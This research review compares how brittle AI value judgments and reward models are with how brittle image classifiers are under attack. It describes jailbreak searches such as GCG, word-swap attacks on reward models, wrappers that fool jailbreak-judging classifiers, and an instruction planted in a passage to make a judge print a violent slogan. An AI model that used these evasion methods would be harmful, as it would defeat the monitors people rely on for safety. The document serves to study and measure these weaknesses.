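An image classifier normally answers in a single pass, whereas a language model can write out its reasoning first. Checking an answer step by step might make a judge less susceptible to a trick phrase. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 give mixed evidence. Reasoning roughly halved the effect of wording on Grok 4.1, but it didn't protect Qwen3-4B from unpleasant stories, and it tended to make Hwang and colleagues' judges easier to persuade. With near-empty answers, it helped the largest Qwen2.5 judge and harmed a smaller one. That test also took a majority vote over five verdicts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The vote may add little protection, because five verdicts from one model share that model's weaknesses.

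Reasoning seems to help most when the judge has enough information to detect a contradiction, as with "should" and "should not". When the input contains a misleading claim, reasoning can give that claim more influence. Tamber and colleagues show that GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting gave a medical passage the top mark for relevance even though it contained an inserted instruction to print a violent slogan. They would have preferred a lower mark or a refusal. But the passage still answered the question, so the top mark is defensible, and one example is not enough to estimate how often such failures occur.

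### Is the problem defined well enough to solve?

Rando and colleagues think research on adversarial inputs to language models may be heading for another decade without meaningful progress. Research on images progressed slowly even though it had a clear goal, a fixed limit on the attacker and a simple measure of success. They argue that the problems are harder with language models in three ways.

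Adversarial problems are harder to define for language models than for vision models, because success depends on vague ideas such as "harmful", and attackers may write anything. They are harder to solve because an attacker can't adjust words gradually like pixels, and automatic searches often find weaker attacks than people do. Adversarial training needs strong automatic attacks, and without them developers end up training against the attacks they already know. The problems are also harder to evaluate, because researchers often use an AI judge to decide whether an attack worked, and that judge may itself be vulnerable. If a defence filters outputs in a similar way to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful outputs that the judge misses.

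These arguments concern chatbots that produce harmful text, follow planted instructions or reveal their training data. Reward models aren't among the examples and avoid some of the difficulties. Tamber and colleagues don't need to define harm, because an attack succeeds when a rejected response outscores a chosen one, which a computer can check without a judge. Their automatic attacks also work very well, so finding attacks is less of an obstacle. Rando and colleagues recommend studying narrow, formal problems of this kind.

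The remaining difficulty is that nothing limits how much an attack can change a response's meaning. Tamber and colleagues cap the number of steps, which limits only the attacker's effort. This matters because an attack can change what a response says, as when the rejected response turned into a warning. Adv-RM and REFORM replace the limit with another model's judgment of what is good, which can be wrong in the same cases as the reward model under test.

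Rando and colleagues also separate progress against typical failures from progress against the worst case. The defences for reward models have clearly made progress against typical failures. Attacks need more steps, fixed edits do less damage, and chatbots can train for longer before quality falls. In the worst case, the combined model still failed against most simple edits and nearly all natural word swaps. Progress against typical failures helps a developer who trains a chatbot and stops early, but it helps much less against a person who can keep trying and needs only one successful attack.

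Moral verdicts don't yet have a formal problem of this kind. Researchers could create one by fixing a list of facts, letting an attacker search for a way of telling them that changes the verdict, and having people reject any version that adds, removes or alters a fact. This would limit changes to the facts instead of changes to the words. Human checks would make the search slow, and people would still disagree about whether a vivid description adds a fact. But a developer could train a judge on the versions that passed, knowing that its verdict should be the same for all of them.

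## Whether value judgments are more brittle than perceptual ones

Tiny changes to pixels fool an undefended image classifier on almost every photograph, natural word swaps fool an ordinary reward model 99% of the time, and retelling a quarrel flips 24% of moral verdicts. The attacks differed in the number of tries, the attacker's access, the starting cases, and the graders who judged success. Any of these differences can move a success rate by tens of points, so the lower figure for moral verdicts may not mean they are sturdier.

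### Budgets and repeated tries

Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on a single try. An attacker who gets ten independent tries at the same case succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

One researcher could therefore report 10% and another 65% for the same attack on the same model.

The calculation assumes that every case is equally vulnerable. If the attack always works on one case in ten and never on the rest, its success rate is 10% after one try and still 10% after ten. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how success varies between cases. *Comparison requires valid measurement* illustrates this with 100 harmful requests to a chatbot. When the researchers made the chatbot's choice of words more random, the average single-try success rate hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the rates varied much more between requests. Repeated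 tries help most with requests that work some of the time.

Counting tries also ignores how much computation each one takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the arithmetic operations an attacker uses for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. If an attack succeeds on the first try against one model and on the tenth against another, its success rate with a budget of ten tries is 100% for both. Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate that processing a text takes two operations per model parameter per token, and calculate how many operations an attack needs to succeed in half of all cases.

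On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, an attack using ready-made templates needed about 23 trillion operations, while GCG, a gradient-guided search for a suffix, needed 400 trillion. The ranking of models can also depend on the attack. A version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training was more resistant than the original to an attack that rewrites its prompt after each failure (75% success, down from 98%), but less resistant to GCG (67%, up from 36%).

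The same estimate shows that some studies allow attacks a lot of computation. A 3-billion-parameter reward model needs about 3 trillion operations to score a prompt and response that total 500 tokens. The longest search that Tamber and colleagues allow runs the model 131,072 times, which would take about 390,000 trillion operations at that length. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, by contrast, had each type of edit applied to a post once and didn't search for a version that would change the verdict.

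Operations are an imperfect unit too. GCG needed 20 times as many operations against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as against the 0.5-billion-parameter one, mostly because the larger model has 14 times as many parameters and each step therefore takes more computation. A person who thinks of a clever argument uses almost no computation.

### Access, starting cases and graders

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tests models that decide whether a chatbot has given a harmful response. Gao left the harmful text unchanged and added something harmless around it, such as an opening refusal. Of the harmful responses that a classifier trained for this task had originally caught, 3.4% got past it with at least one of four such additions. For three small language models prompted as judges, the figure was 57% to 100%. But when Gao used white-box access to the trained classifier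 to search for a suffix that would fool it, the attack worked on 21 of 30 responses.

The choice of starting cases matters as well. RobustBench counts every test image, including those a model gets wrong without an attack, while Tamber and colleagues used only prompts that all the reward models they evaluated had ranked correctly. For a closer comparison, we can count only the images that a classifier initially gets right. Against the best CIFAR-10 model, the attack succeeds on

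$$1 - \frac{73.71}{93.68} \approx 21\%$$

of them. The reward models' starting cases were probably still easier than average, because several models had agreed on them.

Image benchmarks come with labels, but studies of harmful text need a grader. People judged about 45% of the 596 responses Gao used to be harmful. Gao's accuracy figures imply that the trained classifier labeled 53% of them harmful, and the three language models labeled 36%, 8% and 3% harmful. The measured success rate of an attack that produced these responses could therefore be any of those figures, depending on the grader. Gao hadn't tuned the language models' instructions, which may partly explain why they flagged fewer responses than people did.

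Repeated tries also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless responses 87% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an attack that relied on many samples and appeared to be the best, but had the lowest success rate after a correction for false alarms.

LLM judges are also less consistent than image classifiers when there is no attack. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), LLM judges changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their verdicts when they received the same case again, whereas an ordinary image classifier always gives the same picture the same label.

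### The main rates and their threat models

Most of the rates for moral verdicts come from text alone. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 23 open vision-language models moral questions about an image and a text, then tried five ways of changing the verdict. They put a misleading justification in the prompt, wrote one on the image, added symbols such as ticks and crosses to the image, contradicted the model up to five times, or forced its answer to begin with the opposite verdict.

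| Judgment | What the attacker could do | Success or flip rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image label, ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | White-box, each colour value changed by up to 8 levels | 100% | RobustBench |
| Image label, best CIFAR-10 defence | The same | 21% | RobustBench |
| Whether a picture matches its caption, GPT-4.1 mini | Black-box, both altered with the help of another model | 69% | *On Success and Simplicity* |
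| Preference, ordinary reward model | Black-box with scores, natural word swaps for up to 512 steps | 99% | Tamber and colleagues |
| Preference, reward model with combined adversarial training | The same | 97% | Tamber and colleagues |
| Preference, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Black-box, one challenge in favour of the rejected answer | 49% | Dutta and Moharir |
| Harmfulness and similar verdicts, nine models | Black-box, ten challenges from an adaptive persuader | 55% | *Jagged Judges* |
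| Moral verdict, four models | One persuasive cue, no search | 11% | Van Nuenen and Sachdeva |
| Moral verdict, four models | One retelling, no search | 24% | Van Nuenen and Sachdeva |
| Moral verdict on a picture and text, 23 models | Five interventions on text, image or answer, no search | 40% | Liu and colleagues |

The moral verdicts in the last three rows were tested with the weakest attacks. None of these attacks searched through thousands of versions for one that flips the verdict, so the rates would be lower even if moral verdicts were just as brittle. The rates for reward models overstate brittleness, because some of the word swaps changed what the response said.

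In Liu and colleagues' one comparison within the same models and questions, a misleading justification flipped about 43% of verdicts when it was in the prompt and 25% when it was written on the picture. This compares two ways of delivering an argument, but every judgment was moral, so it doesn't show whether value judgments are more brittle than perceptual ones. A low flip rate can also mean that a model failed to detect the change. LLaVA-1.5 7B, an older model, changed about 4% of its verdicts when there was writing on the picture and 91% when the user kept contradicting it, possibly because it reads text in images poorly.

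No published study seems to have attacked the same model's perceptual and value judgments under the same budget. The closest evidence comes from experiments that hold the model and the edits fixed and vary the subject.

### Mathematics and code against chat and safety

Zang and colleagues presented such an experiment, *Reward Auditor*, at ICML 2026. They tested 26 reward models on pairs of responses about mathematics, code, general chat and safety. Some of the models score each response separately, some are language models prompted to compare two responses, and some are chatbots trained directly on preferences, whose word probabilities imply a score.

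Five of the ten perturbations changed the prompt: quotation marks for emphasis, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, and typing errors. The other five changed the responses: synonyms, extra length, structured formatting, translation into another language, and translation combined with extra length and formatting.

For every pair, Zang and colleagues calculated the model's confidence in the better response before the change (M) and after it (M′). They then computed an effect size:

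$$\hat{e} = \frac{\text{average of } (M - M')}{\text{standard deviation of } (M - M')}$$

If confidence falls by an average of 4 percentage points and the standard deviation of the changes is 10 points, the effect size is 0.4. Zang and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the result. If a perturbation had no effect, swapping the confidence values from before and after it would make no systematic difference. They therefore swapped the two values at random in many pairs, repeated this many times, and counted how often the result was as large as the real one. They also corrected for running ten tests on each model, since more tests produce more false alarms.

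On chat, 22 of the 26 models lost confidence significantly under at least one perturbation. Translation lowered confidence significantly in 22 models and synonyms in 20, but extra spaces did so in only three. The paper states that 21 models failed on changes to both prompts and responses, but its detailed results show 15 that failed on both and seven that failed only on changes to responses.

The reward models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety, where confidence fell more often and more consistently. One model, FsfairX, was very steady on code but had large losses on safety. The researchers found the same difference between mathematics and safety when they repeated the test on other benchmarks. They conclude that reward models are robust in objective domains and brittle in subjective ones.

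The same models were tested with the same types of perturbation in every subject, so a stronger model or a larger budget can't account for the difference. But the effect size measures only consistent losses of confidence. If a perturbation raises confidence in half of the pairs and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the effect size is zero, even if many rankings flip. The effect size was also only loosely related to changes in accuracy, with correlations ranging from −0.50 to 0.67 depending on the subject and the perturbation.

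In the reWordBench tests by Wu and colleagues, changes in wording and format reduced an ordinary reward model's accuracy more on reasoning questions than on chat or safety. Some of those changes targeted the format of mathematical answers, so the categories weren't tested with equivalent edits. By contrast, the attacks by Li and colleagues worked far more often on summaries than on logic, mathematics or factual knowledge. The evidence is mixed, but it leans towards preferences being less steady than judgments of correctness.

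*Reward Auditor* also doesn't show whether value judgments are more brittle than perceptual ones, because it includes no perceptual tasks. Mathematics and image recognition both have right answers, but the reward model still receives mathematics problems as text, so robustness on mathematics is weak evidence about robustness on images.

The loss of confidence seems to have practical consequences. Zang and colleagues used the five reward models that were steadiest on chat and the five that were least steady to train two chatbots each, one on clean data and one on perturbed data. The less steady the reward model, the worse the chatbot trained on perturbed data did against the one trained on clean data, with a correlation of −0.88. The change in the reward model's accuracy correlated with the same results at only −0.26. However, this comparison used only ten reward models, and comparing only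 the extremes tends to exaggerate a correlation.

### Whether contested cases explain the gap

Value judgments could flip more often simply because they start closer to the boundary. Suppose a change to the wording shifts a model's score gap by a random amount that follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. A judgment with margin m flips with probability

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

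where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. With a spread of 1, a margin of 3 flips 0.1% of the time and a margin of 1 flips 16% of the time. The second judgment is more than 100 times as likely to flip, although the model is no more sensitive to wording. A judgment with a margin of 3 would also flip 16% of the time if the spread were 3, so a flip rate alone can't distinguish a close case from an oversensitive model.

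This account fits the finding that verdicts on clear moral cases flip less than verdicts on ambiguous ones. *Jagged Judges* found that models disagree most about the verdicts that later change, which this account could also explain. Two chat responses may be almost equally good, while a pair of mathematics answers usually has one right and one wrong.

The exact percentages depend on assuming a bell curve, though. Zang and colleagues often found that changes in confidence didn't follow one. Their test isn't decisive about score gaps, because converting a gap to a confidence between 0% and 100% can distort the shape of the distribution. Heavy tails would matter most for wide margins. With the same spread of 1 but a common heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the flip rate would be 0.7% for a margin of 3 and 9% for a margin of 1, and the ratio between them would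 fall from more than 100 to 13.

A deliberate attacker also weakens the protection that a margin gives. With a margin of 3 and 1,000 independent changes to choose from, the chance that at least one flips the judgment is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00135)^{1000} \approx 74\%$$

An attacker with gradients can calculate which change will mislead a classifier instead of finding one by chance, so even unambiguous images are easy to attack. High confidence in the output doesn't mean that the nearest misleading input is far away. A classifier may be almost certain that a clear photograph shows a panda, but a calculated adjustment to the pixels can still change the label.

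Contested cases therefore probably explain much of the difference in flips after ordinary rewording, but not the success of attacks in general. The adaptive persuader in *Jagged Judges*, for example, did as well on an ordinary sample of safety cases as on a difficult one. A direct test would apply the same perturbations to chat and mathematics pairs with the same initial score gap. If chat still flipped more often, its narrower margins couldn't fully explain the difference.

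### Visual errors without an attacker

Current models also make perceptual mistakes on unaltered pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, layout or objects. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people solved the original.

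The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. Those five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

These results give a real example of tries that aren't independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. With independent errors, it would have answered all 16 correctly in

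$$0.978^{16} \approx 70\%$$

of families. It did much better because it failed repeatedly on a few questions and almost never on the others. Errors also clustered across models. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three questions caused few errors.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. Since 58% of the questions included an image, models were wrong at least about twice as often on those questions as on the rest. By contrast, people were more accurate on vision (84%) than on mathematics and rule-following (76%) in a larger set of candidate questions.

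Extra reasoning helped little with vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, the share of families with 16 correct answers fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. More reasoning can correct a calculation error, but it may not recover a detail the model missed in the picture.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. Neither test measures resistance to attack. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one model fail, so their error rates overstate how often models fail on ordinary pictures. Their variants changed the questions without searching for an error in the model under test. Still, the results show that perception isn't a steady baseline against which only value judgments look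 fragile.

### The case for "more brittle"

Moral verdicts often flip after a single retelling, without any search, whereas random noise has to be heavy before it changes many image labels. This difference could support the view that value judgments are more brittle, but a retelling can replace most of the words in a story, and in that experiment the question changed too. A new photograph of the same scene from another angle would be a fairer counterpart than noise. The variants in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that changes of that size can cause visual errors as well.

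Defences have also worked better for images. Adversarial training stops most attacks on CIFAR-10 images, while combined training hardly reduced the success of natural word swaps against reward models. This is good evidence that developers currently have stronger defences for image labels when pixel changes are limited. It is weaker evidence that value judgments are themselves more brittle, because the text attacker could change the meaning, much as an image attacker with no pixel limit could replace a cat with a dog.

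The best argument that value judgments are more brittle than perceptual ones is that a judge has to respond to reasons, so an attacker can use invented facts and specious arguments as well as meaningless changes to the input. If an attack succeeds through invented facts, that is weak evidence of brittle values, because a judge misled by them may still weigh the reasons soundly. Success through a specious argument is better evidence, because the judge has the facts it needs and still gives a bad reason too much weight.

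### The case for "less brittle"

The opposite view is that perceptual judgments are more brittle, since a very small change to an image can make an undefended classifier mislabel it. By contrast, a cheerful remark hardly changed the average advice of four frontier models, and small edits to Reddit posts flipped few more verdicts than noise alone would.

However, nobody had searched for the most damaging remark or edit, so the ones tested are closer to random noise than to PGD. Image classifiers are also robust to mild random noise. Optimised additions can have a much larger effect, as Raina and colleagues' four-word phrase did on an AI judge. That judge was a small, old model scoring quality, so the result doesn't show that a frontier model's moral verdict would move as far.

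Another argument is that a language model can check its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Kelly and colleagues found support for this on puzzles with right answers, where extra reasoning helped far more than it did with vision. The evidence for value judgments is mixed, because some judges repeated a plea in their reasoning and became easier to persuade.

Models can also be compared with people. People still recognize what is in a subtly altered photograph, but even philosophers' moral choices shift with the wording. Image classifiers may therefore fall further short of human performance than models that make moral judgments. But this comparison favours the moral models partly because people's own moral judgments are inconsistent, and a model that copies human framing effects is still inconsistent.

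### The case for "not comparable"

On the sceptical view, the question has no meaningful answer, because text has no equivalent of the pixel limit and a changed moral verdict isn't always an error. *Comparison requires valid measurement* supports this objection by requiring that success rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and that the grader measure them accurately. The rates in the table don't meet either requirement across all rows.

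The objection to ranking the existing rates is sound, but a better experiment may still be possible. A vision-language model can make both perceptual and value judgments about the same picture. Suppose a photograph shows a man stepping in front of several people in a queue. Researchers could ask the model how many people are waiting and whether the man did something wrong. They could then attack each answer with the same pixel limit, access to the model and number of steps. They could use only pictures for which people agree on both answers and the model reliably repeats its own.

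One complication is that a moral verdict about a picture depends on what the model sees in it. If the attack makes the queue disappear, clearing the man of blame is reasonable. And if a verdict depends on three visible facts, each of which an attack can independently corrupt 20% of the time, at least one is wrong in

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$$

of cases. The verdict won't always change as a result, but it could easily look more brittle than any single perceptual judgment. The researchers would therefore also have to ask the model to describe the scene, and count separately the verdicts that changed while the description stayed correct.

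Researchers could then compare counting and moral questions on which the model starts with the same gap between its two leading answers. If pixel changes still flipped the moral answers more often, while the model described the scene correctly, its value judgments would be more brittle against such changes. If the difference disappeared, narrow margins or misread pictures would be the better explanation. Arguments would need a separate test, because they can't change how many people are in the queue but may legitimately change the judgment of whether the man was wrong to step in front of them.
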